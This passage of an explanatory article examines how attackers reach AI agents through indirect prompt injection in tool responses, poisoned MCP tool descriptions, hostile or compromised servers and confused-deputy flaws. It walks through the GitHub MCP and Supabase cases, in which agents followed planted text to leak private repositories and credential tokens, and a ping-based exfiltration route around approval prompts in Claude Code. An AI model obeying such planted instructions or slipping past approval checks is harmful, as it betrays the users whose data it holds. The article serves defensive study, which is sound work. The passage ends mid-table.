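# How attackers reach an AI agent through its model, its tools and its MCP servers

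## What is an agent made of, and who can write to each part?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has other software carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. Besides producing text in reply to a message, as a chatbot does, an agent can search a database, edit files, run code or send an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) bases its definition on the same loop and adds that an agent keeps state from turn to turn and pursues a goal through a plan of several actions.

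A single party rarely makes a whole agent. One company trains the model, another may deliver it over the internet, and a third publishes the framework (the software that runs the agent's loop). Anyone can write the tools, and the data they fetch can come from anyone with an account on a website they read. The agent's attack surface is every point where an attacker could put something into this system or get something out of it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a trust boundary as any point where content, authority or state moves between parties with different levels of trust or privilege. An agent has many of these boundaries. Text from a web page crosses one when it enters the model's input, and code crosses another when a developer installs a package from a public registry.

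Prompt injection, the attack that comes up most often in this field, is text that leads a model to follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in content, such as an email or a bug report, that the agent will read while doing someone else's task. The attacker then needs no access to the agent, and the user may never see the planted text.

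### One turn of the loop

For example, a coding assistant running on a developer's laptop might have three connections. The first is to the issue tracker of an open-source project, where any stranger can post a bug report. The second is to a private file store that holds unreleased code and the keys to some of the company's other services. The third is to a tool that can send a request to any web address. The developer types, "Look at the newest bug reports and fix the simplest one."

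1. The host, which is the application the developer runs, assembles the context: all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Here that means the host's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the new request.
2. The host sends the context to the model, usually over the internet. The model's output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool (one that lists issues, say) and gives its arguments (the ten newest).
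3. So far nothing has happened outside the model. The host parses the tool call, may ask the developer to approve it, and passes it to the software behind the tool.
4. That software fetches ten bug reports and returns them. This is the tool response.
5. The host adds the response to the context and sends the longer context to the model, which produces its next output.

The cycle then repeats as the model calls tools to read a source file, edit it and perhaps run the tests. It ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

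The model never accesses the tracker or the file store directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in tool-connected agents, treats the host as the security boundary because it stands between the model and everything else and can refuse a call. The review also reports that human approval at step 3 is the primary defence in current research, and often the only one. Step 5 matters just as much because, after it, ten texts by strangers are in the same context as the developer's request, and models sometimes act on such text as if the developer had written it.

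### What passes between host and server

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of a model with a data source. Gaire and colleagues call this the "M × N integration problem". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces those connectors with one common format. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation. The current version of the specification dates from July 2026.

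MCP has three roles. The host runs the loop and holds the conversation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. So in the coding assistant, the issue-tracker server receives requests for issues but receives nothing from the private files unless a tool call includes some of their contents.

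That isolation stops at the host. According to the same page, the host is responsible for combining context from all its clients, so the model reads the bug reports and the private files together, even though they come from separate servers.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the format for the two main parts of the exchange with a server. In the first, the client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally states the arguments the tool accepts. The server may also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The specification's example is a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a single argument for the location. A model can use the description to tell what a tool does and when to use it, so an attacker can hide instructions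 there.

In the second part, the client sends a tool's name and arguments, such as "New York", and the server returns a result. The result is usually text, such as "72°F and partly cloudy", but it can also be an image, audio, a link, an embedded file or structured data. If the server has supplied an output schema, the client should check structured results against it. This check can confirm that a field contains a string, but not that the string is harmless.

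Several smaller features of the format give a server further ways to put text in front of the model or the user:

- Error messages go to the model too. When a call fails because a date lies in the past, clients should pass the server's explanation on, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again.
- A server may answer a call with a request for more input, such as the user's GitHub name, and the host then collects it.
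- The list of tools may change over time. A server can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, and they fetch the new list. In the specification's example a client may keep a list for five minutes.

The July 2026 revision also removed sessions. It dropped the opening handshake, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Gaire and colleagues describe the older arrangement, in which client and server held a continuing session. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, should now return an identifier, which the model has to copy into its later calls. MCP therefore normally relies on the content of tool responses to shape later tool calls, and a host could not block all such influence and still have a useful agent.

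The server's operator writes the tool annotations, even though they look like a safety feature. An annotation can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and the cautious default for an unmarked tool is to assume that it may write and may destroy. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on what annotations can and cannot do, describes every annotation as a hint and tells clients to distrust them unless the server itself is trusted. A host that skips its approval prompt for any tool marked read-only is relying on the operator to have marked the tool accurately.

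The protocol itself enforces little of this. The current tools page recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The November 2025 version was worded more strictly, stating as a principle that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Yet the same document's implementation guidelines acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", which leaves enforcement to whoever writes the host.

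### Servers on the laptop and servers elsewhere

An MCP server can run in either of two places, and the difference decides what an attacker gains by controlling one.

A local server runs on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the client starts the server as a subprocess and they exchange messages through the standard input and output that every program has. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so a malicious one can execute any command the client could. It can do this as soon as it launches, even if the model has not called a tool or read a description. The guidance therefore requires any client that offers one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval first. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox,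 a confined environment with little access to files or the network.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes a remote server as an "independent process" that can handle many client connections over the web. Its code runs on the operator's machine. The user's laptop receives mostly text from the server and sends it whatever the tool calls contain. There are exceptions. During login, for example, a client may fetch web addresses that the server has supplied, and the project's security guidance describes how a malicious server can point these at machines inside a private network.

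Remote hosting also affects who can change a server and when. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions at any time, with no action by the user, while a local server changes only when the user installs an update. The user can inspect that update first, though Schneider thinks few people do. This is a practitioner's impression without a count behind it, but it is very likely right. The Model Context Protocol overview notes that a local server typically serves one client and a remote server many, so a single takeover of a remote server can affect all of its users at once.

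Suppose the coding assistant uses a remote issue-tracker server run by the tracker's company, while its file-store and web-request servers run on the laptop.

### The parts and their writers

Chu divides an agent into seven layers, from the foundation model at the bottom through memory and tool execution to the wider ecosystem and governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. As a theorem, this depends heavily on the layers being cleanly separated, and Chu also observes that information crosses between them in ways that are hard to inspect. A weaker version still holds in practice. For example, a developer can't learn anything about tomorrow's bug reports from even a perfect audit of the model's weights. Sorting the parts by who can write to them helps show how an attacker gets in.

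| Part | Who normally controls it | Who else can write to it | When its content reaches the model or the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The company that trained the model | Anyone who gets material into the training data, or who publishes an altered copy | At every output, though a backdoor (behaviour trained in by an attacker) appears only when its trigger is present |
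| Model delivery service | The model's provider, or the operator of an API router, a service that passes requests and answers along | An attacker who takes over the service | At every turn, in both directions |
| Framework | The developers of the host and its libraries | Maintainers of any package it depends on, and anyone who takes over their accounts | On the machine, as soon as the agent starts |
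| Server code | The server's publisher or operator | Maintainers of its dependencies; an attacker who takes over a release or the hosting | Local: on the user's machine at launch. Remote: on the operator's machine |
| Tool descriptions | The server's operator | An attacker who takes over the server | In the context, as a rule before any call to the tool |
| Tool responses | The server's operator, through its code | Anyone who can write to the data behind them | In the context, after a call |
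| Outside data | The service that stores it | Anyone whom that service allows to post, send or edit | In the context, once a tool fetches it |
| Skills (packages of written instructions, sometimes with code) | The skill's author | Maintainers and registry operators, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Instructions: in the context when the agent loads the skill. Code: on the machine when it runs |

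The last column includes both text that reaches the model and code that reaches the machine. The text can do harm only if the model acts on it, which it may not, whereas the code simply runs. Truong-Le and colleagues, who reviewed 98 sources published up to July 2026, draw the same line when they count attacks. A single package, such as a skill, can carry one attack that depends on the model following written instructions and another that depends on executable code, and they count these separately.

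Their review also distinguishes between when an attack is inserted and when it activates. An attacker might put a sentence into a document in March, an agent might retrieve it in June, and the harmful action might come later still, from a different component. This gap often makes it hard to establish after an incident who wrote the text and when. Of the 284 distinct attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues identified, the largest share works at the level of tools, MCP and actions, while more papers discuss prompt injection than any other class. These figures reflect what researchers and vendors have described, not how often each attack happens in practice.

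### Controlling a server's code and influencing its data

The rows for server code and outside data differ in who can write to them. The company behind the issue tracker controls the code of its MCP server, including what the tools do, what their descriptions contain and how the server formats a response. A stranger who posts a bug report controls none of that, but does choose some of the words in the next response, because the server returns bug reports as people wrote them.

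These are different powers, and separating them gives three kinds of server. An honest server is one whose operator is not an attacker and whose code does what it is said to do. A hostile server is one that an attacker built or published. A compromised server is a genuine one whose code, release or hosting an attacker has taken over. "Honest" describes only the operator and the code, not the data, so an honest server that is working correctly can still return an attacker's text.

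Most of the attackers that Gaire and colleagues list need control of code. They include developers who publish deceptive servers or alter a tool after people have installed it, and supply-chain attackers who slip changes into installers and updates. Insiders can instead misuse a legitimate server with access they already have. The stranger with the bug report needs only the form that the tracker offers to everyone.

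Controlling a server's code gives an attacker far more reach. A hostile operator chooses every description, response and error message and, if the server is local, also has a program running on the laptop. The stranger can only get one passage of text into one kind of response, and has to wait for an agent to fetch it. But the usual software checks, such as reviewing source code, verifying the publisher's signature or pinning a known version, only cover the code. They would find nothing wrong with the issue-tracker server, because the stranger's text is not part of its code.

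Servers with bugs do not fit neatly into this scheme. The MCP project's security guidance describes servers that accept an identifier for stored data from anyone who presents it, so a person who guesses another user's identifier can read or change that user's records. The operator of such a server means no harm and nobody has taken it over, but the server does not count as honest because its code does not do what it is said to do. It becomes compromised if an attacker uses a flaw to take control of its code or hosting.

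## How does text returned by a tool become an action?

Suppose one of the ten bug reports in the coding assistant's context describes an ordinary crash and then includes a request to fetch a key from the private file store and send it to a web address. The developer didn't ask for this, but the honest server passes the report on unchanged. The request reaches the model in the same form as the developer's own words, and what happens next depends on whether the model follows it.

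### One sequence of tokens

On every turn, a language model receives the whole context as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Markers called role tags show where each part begins and whether it came from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train models to obey text under the user tag and to treat text under the tool tag as information. Nothing outside the model enforces this, because the tags are themselves tokens and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they do not create "a hard security boundary".

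Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but in an indirect injection the attacker plants text in outside data that the application fetches. They argued that, for such an application, processing untrusted text is much like running untrusted code. They built test applications on OpenAI models, with tools for search, email and an address book. In one demonstration, text planted in an incoming email led the assistant to send that text on to the user's contacts. They also steered Microsoft's Bing Chat with invisible text on a web page. The paper reports no success rates for these attacks, and not all of them worked well. For example, comments planted in code had much less effect on GitHub Copilot once the code was part of a larger application.

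A model can make the same mistake when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) told a model to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. When an email about a team-building event included a request to confirm receipt, the model sent the confirmation.

To measure the problem, researchers placed a small extra request either in the model's instructions or in the data it had to process. In one case, the task was to judge the sentiment of a passage, and the extra request asked what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question. The separation score counts only the requests that a model answers when they are in the instructions. It is the percentage of those requests that the model does not answer when they are in the data, so perfect separation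 would score 100%. None of the models tested came close, though they are now old.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) help explain why the tags carry so little weight. They put identical passages of web text under five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tag varied, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then put real users' messages under a tool tag. Across four open models, the probe still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output. In these models, text that sounds like a user has much the same internal effect as the user tag, and this effect outweighs that of the tool tag.

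The probe's readings also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when the rating was highest. The surrounding text could have influenced the model in other ways too, so the test is stronger evidence of prediction than of cause. The four models are also fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better.

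### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a similar problem. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by inserting the visitor's text directly into a ready-made command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command and perhaps read the whole customer table. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before filling the blank, so the visitor's text can only be a value to look up.

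*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for agents, as many security engineers do. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A model only predicts the next token, so a host has no separate slot where it can place a bug report and be certain that the model won't follow instructions in it. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data more clearly, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

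David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Here, the agent can open a file store that the attacker cannot. Developers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fully fix this one, and advises them to limit what the system can do once the model has been fooled. He notes that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 because so many sites had launched without protection, and he fears that agents will repeat the pattern.

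*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible. The claim covers models that represent instructions and data in the same way with no enforced separation between them, so it doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture. It also gives developers little information about how often attacks will succeed.

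*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, is a little more hopeful. It treats the database fix as a goal and lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, but doubts that training alone will ever achieve that separation. For the agents people run today, the practical advice is the same as David C's, which is to put firm limits in ordinary software outside the model.

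### Instructions an agent ought to follow

A model that reliably ignored every instruction in its data would be a poor coding assistant. A good bug report might include instructions to install version 3, set the clock to 29 February and open the calendar, and the agent has to carry out those steps to see the bug. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two more examples, learning to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation and following links on a web page.

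The paper compares this to a web browser, which also loads new code while a page is running. But a browser usually knows which address a script came from and can restrict what the script does. An agent has trouble telling where an instruction came from, and the limits on what that instruction can cause often depend on the model's training. A workable rule would have to distinguish the steps that reproduce a bug from the step that sends out a key, and the developer's one-line request doesn't include that distinction.

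### Four conditions for a completed attack

A model that acts on planted text has not necessarily done any harm. The attack on the coding assistant succeeds only if four conditions hold:

1. The planted text reaches the context.
2. The model acts on it.
3. The agent has a tool that can do the harm.
4. Nothing stops the call.

The chance of success is therefore a product in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met:

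P(success) = P(reaches) × P(acts | reaches) × P(tool | reaches, acts) × P(not stopped | reaches, acts, tool)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the planted report is among the ten newest in half of the developer's sessions (0.5), and the model tries to send the key one time in ten when it reads the report (0.1). The web-request tool is switched on in 80% of those cases (0.8), and the developer approves half of the resulting calls without looking closely (0.5). The chance of a leak in one session is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or one in fifty. Over 100 independent sessions, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. Real sessions are not independent, since the same model reads the same report each time, and that would lower the figure, but an attacker can rewrite the report and try again.

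Training the model to resist twice as well would halve the result. Switching off the web-request tool would reduce it to zero, provided the agent had no other way to send data out. That can be hard to confirm because, as Greshake and colleagues point out, even a tool meant only for reading, such as one that fetches a web address, can send data to whoever runs the site in the request itself.

The fourth condition can also fail in unexpected places. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, a simple network test, without asking. Text hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that `ping` makes.

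The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions affect one another. A planted request that looks routine enough for the model to accept may also produce a call that looks routine to the developer. Multiplying average rates of model compliance and human approval from different studies could therefore underestimate the risk.

### What planted text can change

Planted text can influence both the model's tool calls and how it interprets the results. We can distinguish four kinds of change, each of which has a harmless version in the coding assistant.

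| What changes | What a bug report might contain | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of tool | A note that the full error log is on a public wiki | Calls the web-request tool instead of opening the source code |
| The arguments | The wrong file name, `calendar.py` instead of `clock.py` | Opens the wrong file |
| The order of calls | A request to run the tests before changing anything | Runs the tests first and edits afterwards |
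| The reading of a result | A claim that two of the tests always fail on laptops | Ignores two real failures and reports that the fix works |

An attacker would use the same openings to pick a tool that sends data, put a private key in the tool's arguments, have the agent read the key first, or make an alarming result look normal. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the last kind of manipulation by getting Bing Chat to summarize its search results incorrectly.

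The wrong file name and the claim about the tests are false statements that contain no instructions. A filter that looked for commands would let both through, and a model that never followed instructions in its data might still act on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this point about arguments in particular, and concludes that separating instructions from data would not be enough even if someone achieved it. In all four cases the model itself writes the harmful call, so this attack differs from one that alters a call after the model has written it.

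### Setup steps that leak private files

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured how often an agent leaks private data by following instructions in a document. They collected 500 README files from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages. A README introduces a software project and usually explains how to install it. They edited the setup or requirements section of each README to include an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. They gave the READMEs to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server, which they ran.

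The highest success rate in any setting tested was 85%, for a model from early 2025, so it does not give the rate for current agents. Direct commands worked best, while the agent tended to treat gentle suggestions as optional and skip them. Instructions one link away from the README worked better than instructions in the README itself, and success declined beyond two links. Requests to email the file usually failed, perhaps because the model's training had covered email more thoroughly than file transfers. The breakdown by type of action and number of links has only seven trials per cell, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

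In a separate simulation, Kao and colleagues tested four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 150 of the files. They counted how often each model called a function that would have leaked data, and the rates ranged from 46% to 79%. No data had to leave a machine, so these rates mainly measure whether the model acts on the text and are not directly comparable with the 85%. An agent can act on the text without leaking data. OpenDevin, for example, found the private file and issued the correct command to copy it out, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

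People did no better at spotting the instructions. Fifteen participants each reviewed three of the altered files, and none identified the planted instruction as suspicious. Kao and colleagues had asked them to comment on clarity, without mentioning security. Developers normally read a README in much the same way, but a reader looking for an attack would probably find more.

One rule-based scanner that looks for code flagged 90% of the altered files, but also 90% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, when asked whether a file was safe, flagged 90% of the files with an instruction in the text and none of the harmless ones, which is better than you would expect from the study's pessimistic conclusion about detectors. It flagged only 30% of the files when the instruction was behind a link.

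The planted steps are hard to recognise because real setup instructions also involve running scripts, downloading files from remote addresses and copying settings between machines. A step that copies a settings file to a server could be a normal backup in one project and theft in another, with only the server's address differing. The developer may know which servers belong to the team, but the agent can't verify this from the README alone.

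## How can a tool server that works correctly carry an attack?

The issue-tracker server in the coding assistant has an honest operator and no bugs, yet it still delivered a stranger's request to the model. The general argument that a correct server can be the way in has four premises:

1. The server's job is to return content faithfully.
2. Outsiders can write some of that content.
3. The model may treat what they write as an instruction, despite the role tags.
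4. The agent holds authority that the outsiders lack, such as access to a private file store.

If all four conditions hold, a server with no mistakes in its code still gives outsiders some influence over how the agent uses its authority. They don't fully control the agent, because the model may ignore the planted text.

Returning data faithfully normally makes software safer, but here it lets an attacker's instructions reach the agent. A server that returned only the number and date of each bug report would carry no instructions, but it would be nearly useless to the developer. The risk also depends as much on the agent as on the server. The same issue-tracker server does little harm in an agent that can only read public bug reports and show them to the user, because that agent has no authority that an attacker would want.

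### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

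Hardy then struggles to find anyone to blame. The compiler couldn't refuse file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It also couldn't refuse names in its own directory, because some people had legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry every time someone created a sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, but no way to specify which one to use for a particular write.

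Tymshare let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

An agent is a confused deputy in the same sense, but it is harder to protect. The person running the compiler was the one who misdirected it, whereas the developer running the coding assistant is honest and the attacker may have posted the bug report weeks earlier, so checking who is using the agent reveals nothing wrong. The compiler also received the dangerous input in a known place and form, as a file name, while a bug report can contain a request for any action the agent's tools allow, in any wording. Finally, the compiler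 would have made the same mistake on every run, but a model makes it only sometimes, so an agent can pass a test and fail the next day.

Capabilities would solve part of the problem. If the developer's request gave the agent access only to the issue tracker, the planted request for a key would fail. But if the agent also held a capability for the private file store, the model would decide when to use it, and the bug report could influence that decision.

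Security writers also use the term for a narrower problem. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, applies it to proxy servers that an attacker can use to get around a user's consent. The fault lies in how the proxy handles logins, and it can occur without any planted text.

### A public issue and several private repositories

The security company Invariant Labs showed the whole sequence in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub hosts code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and on a public repository everyone can read it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes these steps:

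1. A user connects Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to a GitHub account through the server. The account has a public repository containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones.
2. The attacker posts an issue on the public repository.
3. The user asks the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues there.
4. The agent calls the server and receives the issues, including the planted one.
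5. The agent follows the planted text and reads the private repositories, which the user's account can open.
6. The agent puts what it has found into a pull request on the public repository.

The pull request disclosed the existence of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The planted issue didn't look much like an attack. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post by the developer Simon Willison, quotes its opening. The issue's writer praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked the reader to look through the author's other repositories and add some text. Open-source projects do get requests to credit people. But when the author's own agent carried out this request, the repositories it looked through included private ones.

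GitHub let a stranger open an issue in a public repository, as it is meant to. The server returned the issues the agent had asked for. The agent requested private files through the owner's account, which is allowed to read them. The tool for opening pull requests opened one. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which might have stopped the leak, but Invariant Labs report, without giving a count, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

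The post opens by announcing a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but later explains that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem with server patches alone. The later explanation is accurate. Invariant sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in placing the problem in the agent rather than the server, but the steps above support that conclusion regardless of who reports them.

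This was one demonstration, on an account the researchers had prepared and with a model that is now old, so we can't tell from it how often the attack works. Shen and colleagues describe a GitHub case from early 2025 as a real-world incident in which attackers planted malicious files. That is probably a garbled version of the same demonstration, and Invariant reports no victims.

### A support ticket and a table of tokens

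Supabase provides hosted databases, where many small applications keep their customers' data. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis described an attack through the Supabase MCP server. Willison (2025) quotes and discusses the description in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The scenario involves a customer who can write support tickets and read the replies, and a developer who uses the coding application Cursor with the Supabase server connected.

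1. The customer files a ticket that includes a passage addressed to the developer's agent. It asks the agent to read a table called `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent queries the database through the server, and the planted passage comes back with the other tickets.
4. The agent reads the private table.
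5. The agent writes the contents into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

The tokens in such a table are credentials for other services, so the customer could gain access to more than the database.

Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that determine which rows each kind of user may see. These rules would have prevented an ordinary customer from reading anything in the private table, but the agent connected under the `service_role` role, which they do not restrict. General Analysis wrote that this role bypasses the protections. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses them and says they stay fully enforced, but acknowledges that the server was running at a higher privilege in this case. The two accounts agree on the facts, since the database enforced its rules correctly and those rules exempt the role the agent used.

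This is almost exactly what happened with Hardy's compiler. A program had broad access for a good reason, since developers need to see all the tables, and used it on behalf of a person who had none. Supabase also said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, but leaks could have gone unnoticed.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison calls the combination behind both cases the "lethal trifecta". The agent can read private data, takes in content that an attacker can write, and can send data back to the attacker. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak.

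| | GitHub demonstration | Supabase scenario | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The user's private repositories | The table of tokens | Unreleased code and keys |
| Untrusted content | An issue on a public repository | A customer's support ticket | A stranger's bug report |
| Way out | A public pull request | A new message in the ticket | A request to any web address |
| Servers involved | One | One | Three |

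The bottom row matters when choosing which servers to install. Willison observes that most attacks of this kind rely on users combining several servers, but the GitHub and Supabase servers can each supply all three elements alone. In the coding assistant, by contrast, the publishers of the three servers might not know of one another. Each could review its own product thoroughly and find no path for a leak, because there is none until the developer connects all three servers to the same host. Shen and colleagues describe this as chaining harmless tools into an exfiltration path.

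Willison notes that Supabase's read-only mode would have prevented the leak in this scenario, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. But the three-part test covers only leaks. An attacker who wants to delete a table needs only an agent that reads the planted text and has a tool that can delete, even if the agent has no private data and no way to send it out. Hardy's user destroyed the billing records without reading them.

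### How many tools leave the path open?

These two cases show that the path exists, but not how common it is. In September 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues at Arizona State University examined 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers and confirmed that 95 of the tools could carry an attacker's instructions to the model (*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*).

The study's threat model assumes a benign user who makes ordinary requests and a benign server that may pass on outside content without making it safe. The agent tries to do what the user wants, but instructions in a tool response may influence it. The attacker is a remote third party who cannot alter the server, the client or the model, but can publish something openly, post through a normal account on a platform, or influence a package or repository that the user later downloads. The study excludes hostile servers, so its results apply only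 to servers that work correctly.

For the attacker's text to arrive as a usable instruction, the study requires four preconditions, each with its own rating scale:

- **Payload fidelity.** The text reaches the context more or less as the attacker wrote it. A tool that returns a page word for word rates high, and one that summarises it rates low.
- **Attacker control.** An outsider can write to the source. The rating is high if this takes no login, medium if it takes an account or role on the platform, and low if it would take access to the user's own machine.
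- **Expressive output.** The format can hold an instruction. Free text can, while a hash, an identifier or a choice from a fixed list can hardly do so.
- **Absent sanitisation.** Nothing in the server removes or neutralises instructions on the way through. Length limits count as partial protection, and escaping, filtering or redaction as effective.

Zhang and colleagues drew their 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and took up to ten tools from each. The sample included both the GitHub and Supabase servers, as well as others that searched the web, controlled a browser, or read messages in Slack and Discord. To test a tool, they planted a harmless marker in a source they controlled, such as the body of an issue, then called the tool and looked for the marker in its output. Next, they replaced the marker with real injection text inside their own copy of the server, which kept attack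 text off public services, and checked whether the text came out still readable as an instruction.

A tool is therefore "vulnerable" in this study if it leaves a path open for the attacker's text, whether or not any model obeys that text. The researchers chose this criterion because success against a particular model depends so much on the model and the wording. That is reasonable, but it means that 95 out of 177, or 54%, is not an attack success rate. These 95 tools satisfy two of the four premises, the ones about the server and the outsiders. The other two are that the model obeys the text and that the agent has enough authority, which depends on what each user has connected.

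The other 82 tools are not known to be safe. Some probably are, because they return no outside content. The researchers couldn't test others without a paid subscription they lacked, or without destroying something or doing something strangers would see. So 54% is a minimum for this sample. It doesn't apply to all MCP servers, because the researchers chose popular, open-source ones that all read outside data.

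Zhang and colleagues used one path to hijack an agent. They connected the agent to the server for Chrome's developer tools and gave the browser invented login data. When they asked the agent to summarise a page, text on the page led it to run a script that sent the login data to a server the researchers controlled.

### Safe by accident

The study's main aim was to test whether an analyst can spot vulnerable tools from their names, descriptions and input formats alone. This is useful because outsiders can't inspect every server. Of the 18,770 servers the researchers counted in the official MCP Registry, 3,007 (16%) offered a remote address but neither a released package nor a link to source code. The researchers also found that 1,210 of the 18,770 (6.4%) required the user to supply a secret, such as an access key, before connecting.

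The group's program, MCPSec, uses a language model to guess how data moves through each tool, then rates the likely path on the four preconditions. It caught 94 of the 95 confirmed tools, but it flagged 143 of all 177 tools (81%), and flagging every tool would have caught all 95. A simpler agent given the same descriptions flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95. The simpler agent's misses tended to come from treating operations such as merging a pull request or fetching a user's profile as trusted, even though other people write the pull request's title and the profile's biography.

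A tool that writes data can also return text written by someone else. Zhang and colleagues found from the Slack server's source code that a tool for changing a user group's name may return the group's existing description along with the new name. Whoever wrote that description could have put instructions in it. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no paid workspace.

Of the 143 tools that MCPSec had flagged in the study, 132 (92.3%) had no sanitisation, 5 had partial filtering and 6 had effective protection. The group did not report the figure for all 177 tools. Because MCPSec selects tools that look risky, and sanitisation is one of the things it rates, the flagged tools may well have less of it than the rest.

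When the researchers read the source code of the 143 flagged tools, they judged the predicted attack implausible for 35 and only partly plausible for 3. Of these 38 tools, 24 reduced the outside content to something like a count or a status code, and 22 summarised or reformatted it (some did both). Deliberate protection played a part in only 6. Most of the 38 were unlikely to carry an attack because their ordinary function happened to remove the attacker's words, and an update that made their output more informative could remove that protection.

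### Issue comments and an account balance

Zhang and colleagues contrast a tool that passes on issue comments with one that returns an account balance. The two tools differ in which of the four preconditions they meet.

| Precondition | Tool that returns issue comments | Tool that returns an account balance |
|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | High: the comments arrive as written | Low: the bank calculates the number |
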